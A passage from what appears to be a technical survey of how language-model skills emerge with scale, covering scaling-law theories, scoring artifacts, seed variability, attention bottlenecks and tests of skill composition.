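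The theory is hard to test on real text, where nobody knows the quanta in advance, because it allows for polygenic predictions, which depend on many quanta. A sharp curve suggests one quantum and a gradual curve suggests many, so both fit the theory. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete pieces. They accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

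### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises in equal steps from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 percent to 1.3, 11 and 60 percent.

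They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer, and found that the improvement became smooth and predictable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this may not measure skill at arithmetic. A model that answers 9,211 when the sum is 4,211 has most of the digits right but is off by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem in a task that asks models to unscramble words. Edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was not closely related to the share of words that models got exactly right.

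Smooth scores for multiple-choice questions can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which is better. Neither model uses the question, so a model could improve smoothly from the first score to the second without gaining any knowledge.

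Giving partial credit doesn't always remove the jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported three text-generation tasks on which performance rose suddenly under every available score, including several that reward partly correct answers.

The argument about scoring is right that the share of correct answers can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. The rise still matters, because someone who needs a correct ten-token answer gets it 11 percent of the time from one model and 60 percent of the time from the other. A smooth score may also measure something other than the skill, so a smooth curve is not good evidence that the skill itself grew smoothly.

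### The same data with different seeds

Most of the curves in this dispute come from a single training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their random seed. If the data distribution and model size determined which skills a model acquires, these runs should have produced models with similar skills.

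In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that handled them badly. A researcher with one model per size would see a sudden breakthrough if one model happened to fall in the low group and the next larger one in the high group, though other random seeds at the same sizes gave a smooth line.

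The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Both can be true because a moderate rise in the chance of success, such as from 40 to 60 percent, is enough to change the most common result from failure to success.

Still, successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. The task therefore required a minimum network size, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure without thresholds, so the scoring did not create them.

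Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers randomized only the last attention layer and the output layer of models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions of the model with half a billion weights scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every version scored around 25 percent or better. A model three times as large reached that level when exam questions made up only 10 percent of the mixture.

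Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the split mostly separates models that had learned to reply with a valid option from models that had not. It is weak evidence of how well the models knew the subjects. The split did not appear in the 80 versions' average training losses, which formed a single smooth peak, but their losses on the exam questions formed separate clusters.

A third experiment concerned grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb ("Will the dog that can swim bark?"). A cruder rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first ("Can the dog that swim will bark?"). Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, along with other sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When 90 percent of these other sentences favoured the English rule, most six-layer models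 applied it every time, but some applied the crude rule every time. Even when all of these other sentences favoured the English rule, models trained from some random seeds still learned the crude one. In these experiments, the data changed how likely a model was to learn each rule but did not determine which one a particular model learned.

### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what changes inside a model when a skill appears. The study used ten Pythia training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with copies of each model saved throughout training. In one task, the model was given the digits from 1 to 9, then the digits from 1 to 8, and had to predict the next 9.

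All ten runs learned this at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the jump.

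The sudden rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads. An attention head computes a table of weights, called its attention pattern, for how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 influential heads from the first copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. In the digit task, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and another that found the matching place in the earlier sequence. The researchers got similar results on three other tasks, including one where the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

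The intervention made each skill appear earlier, but usually only slightly. After the early part of training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the gain was at most 0.7 percent of the run. The experiment shows that attention was what the network still lacked just before the skill appeared, but not that the rest of the network had been ready for long.

Experiments with artificial data give stronger evidence that learning can be delayed until a model finds the right attention pattern. In one task, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. The model has to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. A longer row leaves the calculation the same but makes the three relevant cells harder to find. Loss plateaus lasted longer with longer rows, and with 512 cells no model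 made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right cells, the models began to learn after about 100 training steps, regardless of row length.

Frequency cannot explain this difference, because the data required the same skill at every length. The network's design also mattered. More attention heads sped up learning, probably because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, an alternative design that learns fixed connections between positions, was about ten times faster than a transformer on a parity task but did worse on the rows of cells. These results cover only simple skills and models with fewer than a billion weights, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether they hold for more sophisticated ones.

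### A regular order of acquisition

Chance may affect when a model learns a skill, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that different models learn skills in a fairly regular order. They followed models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, through up to a trillion tokens of training, and recorded when each model first reached 80 percent accuracy on each of a range of simple tasks. They then compared the orders by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

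Copying came early in every model. Changing letters between upper and lower case came next, then changing word forms, such as "run" to "running", then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and many combined tasks came late or not at all.

Liu and colleagues propose that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple tasks before the tasks composed of them. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING", no earlier than its components. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the components, and in three cases before both. A model can evidently learn a combined task without first learning every component the researchers identified.

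The agreement between models also depends on how one defines the moment of learning. When Liu and colleagues defined it as reaching a certain fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs to below 0.1. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold also leaves all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learn the rest.

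Skills can appear in a stable order even if their timing is random. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 training steps of a Pythia model. Two runs with different seeds could therefore learn a skill thousands of steps apart and still appear to learn it at the same time. Chance can shift when a skill appears by that much without making a model learn three-step arithmetic before copying.

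It is less clear that frequency produces the order. Two of the models were trained on very different mixtures, Amber's mainly natural language and Crystal's with much more code, yet the orders in which they learned the tasks correlated at 0.87. Perhaps the tasks rank similarly by frequency in both mixtures, or perhaps some tasks are harder for any transformer. Liu and colleagues did not count how often the training text calls for each task, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

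The learning curves of tasks with similar internal representations also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, accounting for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. But the method derives a task's representation from prompts that the model answered correctly, so it cannot forecast a skill the model doesn't yet have.

### Difficulty and prerequisites

The original quantization model gives every quantum the same threshold τ. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets the threshold vary, so that a model can learn skill k once

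D ≥ T_k / p_k

Here T_k is the number of relevant tokens a model needs to learn the skill. If a skill needs 10,000 relevant tokens and comes up once in a million tokens, the model has to train on 10 billion tokens of text to learn it. A skill that comes up a tenth as often but needs only 100 relevant tokens takes 1 billion, so the model learns the rarer skill first.

Minniti and colleagues go further and let difficulty depend on what the network has already learned. Computing x⁸ directly is hard, for example, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

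κ / p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ, the *conditional complexity*, measures how hard it is to learn given the network's current skills. They derive this from the way training adjusts weights, under the simplifying assumption that examples which don't need the skill contribute nothing towards it. When they gave networks 64 parity puzzles of equal difficulty, frequency predicted the order well, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between how common a puzzle was and how late the networks learned it.

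The effect of frequency is more complicated when one skill can build on another. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task could use the answer to its "parent". The networks learned the parents first when child tasks were only 1.1 times as common as parent tasks. When child tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by solving them directly without using the parent's answer. The target tasks were the same in both cases, so the data mixture changed the order of learning and, it seems, how the networks solved the harder child tasks.

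Even a complete count of how often a text calls for each skill would give only p, not κ. By definition, κ depends on the network's weights at that point in training, which depend on the seed and on the skills the network has already acquired.

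## Whether the statistics of text set the rate of learning

The quantization model depends on skill frequencies that nobody can measure directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead start from two quantities that researchers can measure without identifying the skills. They use these to predict the exponent with which the loss falls as the training text grows, with no adjustable constants. No other distributional theory has made such an exact prediction about language models. But a rival theory, also from 2026, derives the exponent from the network's design.

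### From fading correlations to a falling loss

A word usually reveals more about the next word than about one fifty places later. To measure this, Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often token b follows token a at a distance of n tokens with how often it would do so by chance:

C(a, b; n) = P(a, then b after n tokens) − P(a) P(b)

The largest singular value of this table measures the strongest correlation at distance n. It falls roughly as n^−β.

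A learner has only a finite sample of D tokens, and the random error in its counts shrinks as 1/√D. A correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^−β is larger than about D^−1/2. The longest usable context is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second quantity is the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, H_n. It falls towards a limit H_∞ as the context grows, and the theory assumes that the remaining gap shrinks as n^−γ. If a model uses the context up to n* well and gains nothing from anything earlier, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting n* into the gap gives

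excess loss ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.325 / 1.76, or 0.185. Ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the excess loss to 65 percent of its original value. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the exponent should be 0.141, and ten times as much text should cut the excess loss only to 72 percent.

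The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach. If it learned this slowly, the exponent would depend on that slow learning rather than on the statistics of the text, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect in shallow networks. In their transformer, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached their limits faster than the overall loss was predicted to fall, as the assumption requires.

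### How well the prediction holds

The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths have the same shape, so multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) should make them coincide. They did so on both collections, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its margin of error. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88 ± 0.06.

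The overall loss also fell at about the predicted rate. On TinyStories, the predicted exponent was 0.172 to 0.198. A fit to the first five points of the learning curve gave 0.177 to 0.195, but a fit to the first twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. Some drift is expected because the theory stops applying once the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read. On WikiText, the prediction was 0.116 to 0.166, and a fit to all eight points gave 0.147 to 0.161.

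WikiText is a looser test than these figures suggest. The central estimate of γ rests on only three context lengths, and β has a margin of error of 0.16. There are also far too many possible contexts to tabulate, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained on a large share of the text. Several network designs gave consistent values, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. But anyone using the theory to forecast a training run would first need a well-trained model.

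The tests also used small models, most with about 98 million weights, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the measured β applies only to shorter distances. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

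*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that the data analysis leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. The formula applies only to the excess above this irreducible part, but the fits use the total loss. Suppose the loss is 3 nats, of which 1.7 are irreducible, and the excess falls with an exponent of 1/3. Ten times the data cuts the excess from 1.3 to 0.60 and the total from 3 to 2.30. A power law fitted to these totals would have an exponent of 0.115.

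Cagnetta and colleagues left out the irreducible part of the loss when they estimated both γ and the observed slope. The two could therefore agree and still differ from the exponent of the excess loss. This means their exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 are not directly comparable with those from fits that include the irreducible part.

The same omission affected the evidence for the quantization model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used and found that including an irreducible loss raised the exponent α from 0.083 to about 0.16. If the higher value is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of about −1.16, which is closer to the −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues estimated from their groups of tokens.

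### Power laws from data that has none

Both distributional theories attribute the power law in the loss to power laws in the text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as a leading hypothesis, but adds that the exponents also depend on how a network learns and how developers prepare the data.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the idea on data without power laws. They linked 8,192 points at random, with about 13 links per point, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from one point to a random neighbour. Correlations in such a sequence fade exponentially, much faster than under a power law. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, and their losses still followed power laws, with average exponents of 0.75 for the amount of data and 1.03 for the number of weights. When fitted to the losses for different amounts of data, the best exponential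 curves had 24 times the squared error of the power laws.

A predictor that estimates each transition's probability by counting over D observations has an excess loss that falls as 1/D, whatever the probabilities are. Since 1/D is itself a power law, a power law in the loss is weak evidence of one in the data. The value of the exponent is more informative.

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on data increasingly close to real language, starting with text generated from a bigram table (how often each token follows each other token), then text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally real web pages.

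| Training text | Exponent for weights | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for weights clearly differs between bigrams and the other texts. The other differences are no larger than the variation between fits on the same text. So this experiment undermines the argument that power-law losses must come from power-law data, but suggests that the data can affect the exponent.

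### An exponent from the softmax

A language model's last layer gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When only two tokens are plausible, a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives it 0.993. To bring the probability closer to 1, training must therefore keep increasing the lead. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this alone can make the loss follow a power law.

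Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, give a geometric account of the same effect. Let s be the overall scale of the logits. Once a model has roughly learned which answer is right, it still has a noticeable loss only on near ties, where the two best answers differ by less than about 1/s before scaling. The share of such cases shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². If t is training time, then

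ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Doubling the scale of the logits halves the loss but takes eight times as long. When a model reads its training text only once, each step uses new text, so the same exponent should describe how the loss falls with data. The exponents Cagnetta and colleagues predict imply that halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 140 times as much on WikiText.

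This derivation requires the correct probabilities to be peaked, with most of the weight on a few tokens, but it doesn't require a power law in the data. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to learn nearly flat probabilities, its loss fell much faster, roughly exponentially. With peaked probabilities, the loss fell as a power law whose exponent settled near one-third. The excess loss in Pythia models also fell with exponents close to one-third.

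The details of this explanation changed within the year. In the Pythia models, the last layer's logits stopped growing while the loss kept falling, so the last layer could not be the only cause. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore traced the later slowdown to attention, which uses a softmax to divide its weight among earlier positions. They trained a model with 160 million parameters to match another model's logits by squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The last layer's logits levelled off, but those in some attention heads kept growing, and late in training the loss still followed a power law with an exponent of about one-third. This is good evidence that attention can slow training in the predicted way, though it comes from one small model.

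### Fixed exponents and changing coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument from training time to model size. They propose that the loss of a large, well-trained model is

L = c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L_0

Here m is the width of the model (the number of entries in the vector that represents each token), ℓ is the number of layers, and L_0 is the irreducible loss. The width term arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The depth term arises because many layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out. On this view, changing the training text changes the coefficients (the c's) but not the exponents.

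Their fit to Chinchilla, a set of models DeepMind trained for a 2022 scaling study, gives c_D = 1,084, c_m = 381, c_ℓ = 2.98 and L_0 = 1.785. For a model with a width of 4,096 and 40 layers, trained on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.108 + 0.093 + 0.075 + 1.785, or about 2.06 nats. Ten times as much data would reduce the first term to 0.050 and leave the others unchanged.

Liu and Gore also fitted the formula, or parts of it, to Pythia and to Farseer, another family of models. When they let the exponents vary, the exponent for training time ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 in four Pythia models. For Chinchilla they got 0.34 for data, 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth. For Farseer they got 0.35 for data and 0.30 for the number of weights, where the theory predicts one-third for both if width and depth grow in proportion. These values are close to the predictions, but not all are within the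 margins of error, since the 0.30 has a standard error of only 0.01.

The fits also leave out models with too little training, on the grounds that the formula describes only the later stage. Liu and Gore dropped the 80 highest-loss results from the 404 in Farseer. That is reasonable for a law about well-trained models, but it removes some of the results most likely to show a different exponent.

The claim that text affects only the coefficients has less support than the exponents do. The estimated c_D is about 920 for Farseer, 1,080 for Chinchilla and 2,180 for Pythia, but these families differ in design and training settings as well as text. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large batches explain part of its high value, and they present fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Barkeshli and colleagues' bigram result looks like a counterexample, but it may fall outside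 the theory's scope because the probabilities in their bigram text were much less peaked than those in web pages. The bigram text had an entropy of about 5.4 nats per token, compared with 3.2 for web pages.

### Comparing the measured exponents

In the quantization model, if loss falls as a power law in the number of weights with exponent α, it also falls as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent α/(1 + α). Three sets of fits can be compared with this prediction.

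| Fit | Measured for weights | Measured for data | Quantization model's prediction for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Farseer, fitted by Liu and Gore | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The original Chinchilla values fit the quantization model fairly well, but the refitted values do not, whatever the choice of α. The model's exponent for data, α/(1 + α), is always smaller than its exponent for parameters, α, while the refitted exponent for data is the larger of the two. Setting both exponents to one-third matches the refitted values much better.

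This counts against the simplest quantization model, but it doesn't establish a universal value of one-third. The original and refitted exponents come from the same experiments, and the change from 0.28 to 0.37 is as large as many of the differences the theories are meant to explain. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each size of Chinchilla model separately, the exponents for data mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6. The results also depended on which range of models they included. A 2020 study reported an exponent of only 0.095 for data, probably because its fit assumed zero irreducible loss.

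### Limited data or limited training steps

The two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues study models that are large enough and trained well enough for the amount of text to be the main limit. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps limits ordinary training, and that the amount of text seems to matter because each new step uses new text. They suggest that the data-dependent exponents describe early training, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat, and that the exponent becomes one-third once the predictions are peaked.

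Kühn and colleagues show how both exponents can arise in one model. They consider many separate tasks whose frequencies fall as k^−ν with rank k. The error on each task falls with an exponent of one-third, but the total error falls with exponent

min{1/3, 1 − 1/ν}

If ν = 1 + α, the second value is α/(1 + α), the quantization model's exponent for data. Rare tasks therefore determine how quickly the total error falls if α is below 0.5, and the softmax does if α is above 0.5. For example, with α = 0.25, the total error falls with an exponent of 0.2.

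If a learner can represent only the most common tasks, its error instead falls towards a floor set by the tasks it lacks, with an exponent of one-third. This could explain the Pythia results even if the frequencies of skills matter a great deal. Each Pythia model has a fixed size and each fit includes a separate floor, so the fitted floor would include the loss from skills the model never learns. An exponent of one-third in such a fit therefore can't rule out the quantization model.

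To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the amount of distinct text and the number of training steps independently. Researchers could train large models on several amounts of text, with several numbers of steps for each amount. They would need at least two kinds of text with equally peaked next-token probabilities but different values of γ/(2β). Artificial languages would suit this because researchers can set γ and β separately.

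If the text is the limit, extra steps on the same text should soon stop helping, and the lowest loss reached should fall at a different rate for each kind of text as the amount of text grows. If steps are the limit, extra passes should keep reducing the loss with an exponent of one-third for both kinds, and new text should add little once the collection is diverse enough. The loss could also approach a floor at the softmax's rate while the floor falls at the rate set by the text. The fits would have to include an irreducible loss in every case.

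The researchers would also have to retune the learning rate for every run. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, on a one-layer network. With Adam, the standard choice for language models, the part of the loss due to small logits fell with an exponent of 0.48 over training steps, and the part due to misdirected weights with an exponent of only 0.08. The loss in a run with a fixed learning rate therefore did not follow a single power law. But when Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each amount of data, the loss fell with data at an exponent of 0.341 for both Adam and plain gradient descent. Adam's best learning rate fell by nearly half for every tenfold increase in data.

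Tuning may not remove every effect of the optimizer. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) found that the exponent for model size varied with the optimizer in a simpler regression problem. They don't know whether this carries over to large language models.

### Average loss and particular abilities

Even if the experiment settled the matter and one formula predicted the loss of every future model, that formula might not predict how often those models would answer correctly. In the simplest version of the softmax theory, the learner ranks the answers correctly from the start and only becomes more confident. Its loss falls as a power law with an exponent of one-third, but its error rate is zero throughout.

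The same change in training can make error fall faster and loss fall more slowly. Kühn and colleagues show that with a constant learning rate, both fall as t^−1/3 late in training, where t is training time, so training for 1,000 times as long cuts each to 10 percent of its earlier value. If the learning rate instead falls as t^−1/2, error falls as t^−5/12 and loss as t^−1/6. The same extra training then cuts error to 5.6 percent but loss only to 32 percent.

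The formulas also don't describe what a model learns. Suppose someone edited a very large collection of web pages so that every sum had the answer to the corresponding subtraction, with "7 + 2 =" always followed by 5. Sums make up so little of the text that γ, β and the coefficients would hardly change, and either theory would predict almost the same loss curve for both versions. But a model that learned arithmetic from the edited pages would subtract when given a plus sign.

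## Combinations of skills that no training text contains

Suppose that understanding text draws on 1,000 basic skills, such as recognizing a metaphor or inferring a cause. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five of them. Ten trillion tokens of training text make 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If each passage used five skills, the whole collection could contain at most 1.2 percent of the combinations. Passages that used more skills would cover more, since ten skills contain 252 groups of five. But 10,000 skills taken eight at a time give about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, far more than any collection of text contains.

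These combinations are a good test of the limit claim, since the text contains every part and lacks only the whole.

### From falling loss to combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal try to derive competence at combinations of skills from the scaling law. They describe language as a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. They assume each text arises from k skills picked independently at random.

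To measure understanding, they imagine adding multiple-choice questions to the texts. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know who feared violence, so if a model gives each group a probability of one half, its whole loss on that question is excess loss. A model's competence at a skill or group of skills is its success rate on questions in texts that need all of those skills.

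By the scaling law they use, ten times the data and ten times the weights roughly halve the excess loss. If a text counts as a mistake when the loss on its questions is at least 0.5, an average loss of 0.05 means mistakes in at most 10 percent of texts. Those mistakes could still all fall on the same few skills. Random mixing prevents this, because any large set of texts then involves nearly every skill. If θ is the share of texts with mistakes, at least 1 − α of the skills have mistakes in no more than βθ of their texts whenever

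H(θ) < kθ × K(αβ, α)

Here H(θ) is −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), and K(a, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities a and b. With mistakes in 10 percent of texts and eight skills per text, at least 80 percent of skills have mistakes in no more than 31 percent of their texts. With mistakes in 5 percent of texts, that limit falls from 31 percent to 17 percent.

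To cover pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two by two. Each double text uses 16 skills, or eight random pairs. If 5 percent of single texts contain mistakes, at most 10 percent of double texts do, so the first calculation also applies to pairs. At least 80 percent of pairs have mistakes in no more than 31 percent of their double texts. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the size of the groups of skills that a model handles equally well. In their illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of 10,000 single skills, and one trained on 10 trillion tokens does equally well on most groups of eight skills.

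### What the proof assumes

Arora and Goyal prove the statement about the graph. They assume that skills mix at random, that the scaling law holds, and that the loss on the questions stays within about 10 percent of the excess loss on ordinary text. They partly support the last assumption by showing that wherever a model has excess loss ε, there is a two-way question that it gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But answering that question only requires picking which of two lists contains the next word, which is a poor test of comprehension.

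The argument depends mostly on the scaling law, which describes the loss on new text. If skills mix at random, new text contains many combinations that the training text lacks, so a model with a low loss on new text must already handle many of them. The theorem shows that this success extends to most skills and groups of skills, but it doesn't explain how a network achieves it.

Joining texts also weakens what "combining" means. The two skills in a pair may come from unrelated passages, so the model may only have understood each passage separately. The proof doesn't require it to apply one skill to the result of another.

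Real text also mixes skills unevenly. Tax law often appears with arithmetic and rarely with limericks. A pair of skills that almost never occurs together barely affects the loss, so a low loss doesn't show that a model can combine them. Arora and Goyal allow for several clusters of text, such as news and science, with random mixing inside each, but their theory then can't predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster.

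*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a different graph, which links two skills if they appear together in at least one text. It assumes that a model can combine any skills connected by a chain of links. In a random graph, a large connected group forms once the average skill has more than one link. If γ is the share of skills in that group, the probability that a model can combine m skills is at least γ^m. With an average of 1.5 links per skill, γ is 0.58 and the bound for five skills is 7 percent. With an average of three links, the bound is 74 percent. This would explain a sudden rise in the ability to combine skills only if a chain of links is enough for a model to combine them.

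### Several skills in one text

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested chatbots using 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics. They asked each chatbot to write about a random topic and demonstrate k random skills in at most k − 1 sentences. One request was for a text about duelling that used self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got full marks for 94 percent of skill pairs and 36 percent of groups of five skills, counting the best of three attempts. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, got full marks for 28 percent of pairs and 2 percent of groups of three.

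They also estimated how many of these combinations the training text could have contained. After they removed the most common skills, the average skill had a frequency of at most 1.44 percent in a large open collection of 50 billion sentences, and the average topic at most 0.22 percent. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

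The collection could therefore contain at most about 7 percent of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent under the strictest grading, so over 40 percent of its successes would have been on combinations the collection didn't contain. With six skills, the collection could contain only 0.1 percent of combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 percent.

Yu and colleagues tested only pairs of skills for independence. If groups of five skills occurred 1.8 times as often as independence implies, the text could have contained every successful combination. Groups of six would have to occur about 80 times as often as independence implies, so the six-skill result is much stronger evidence. Both estimates assume that GPT-4's unpublished training data resembled the open collection.

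Newer models also often fail to follow many instructions at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with several instructions at a time. Given eight instructions, they followed each one 40.7 percent of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. If each instruction had independently had a 40.7 percent chance of being followed, the models would have followed all eight only 0.08 percent of the time. The successes therefore strongly tended to occur together, probably because success rates varied widely between models and between requests.

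Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tried to teach a model directly to combine skills. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, training it further on a small set of 13,957 texts by GPT-4 that each showed one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, while the test used other kinds, such as logic and everyday physics. When the model had to combine three skills, the share of its answers that earned full marks rose from 4 to 37 percent. For four skills, which no fine-tuning text combined, the share rose from 1 to 9 percent.

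The single-skill texts covered all the skills, including those in the test, but they don't explain the gain, because a model fine-tuned on them alone scored only 5 percent when it had to combine three skills. Zhao and colleagues note that their result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which deals only with skills that appear in the training data. The model seems to have learned something general about combining several skills in one text, although its pretraining data probably included all of these skills and some combinations of them.

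### One function applied to the result of another

A text can contain a metaphor and a syllogism without either depending on the other, but in a computer program or a multi-step argument, each step uses the result of the one before. In recent experiments, language models have had much narrower success with this second kind of combination.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on chains of simple functions, such as sorting the letters of a string or shifting each letter forward by one. They then tested them on chains that were not in the training data. Earlier experiments of this type had produced results ranging from near failure to perfect scores.

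Pruthi and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to chains of operations that look new but compute the same function as a chain in the training data. For example, sorting the letters of "cab" and then shifting each one forward gives "bcd", and so does shifting first and then sorting. The order matters only if the string contains a z, because z shifts to a. A model that has seen one order can therefore get most answers right for the other without combining anything. When they removed these overlaps between training and test, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers fell to near zero.

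A larger model, Llama 3-8B, also became much better at predicting the output of code when its fine-tuning examples included equivalent combinations. A test that counts any new sequence of functions as a new combination can therefore greatly overstate what a model has learned.

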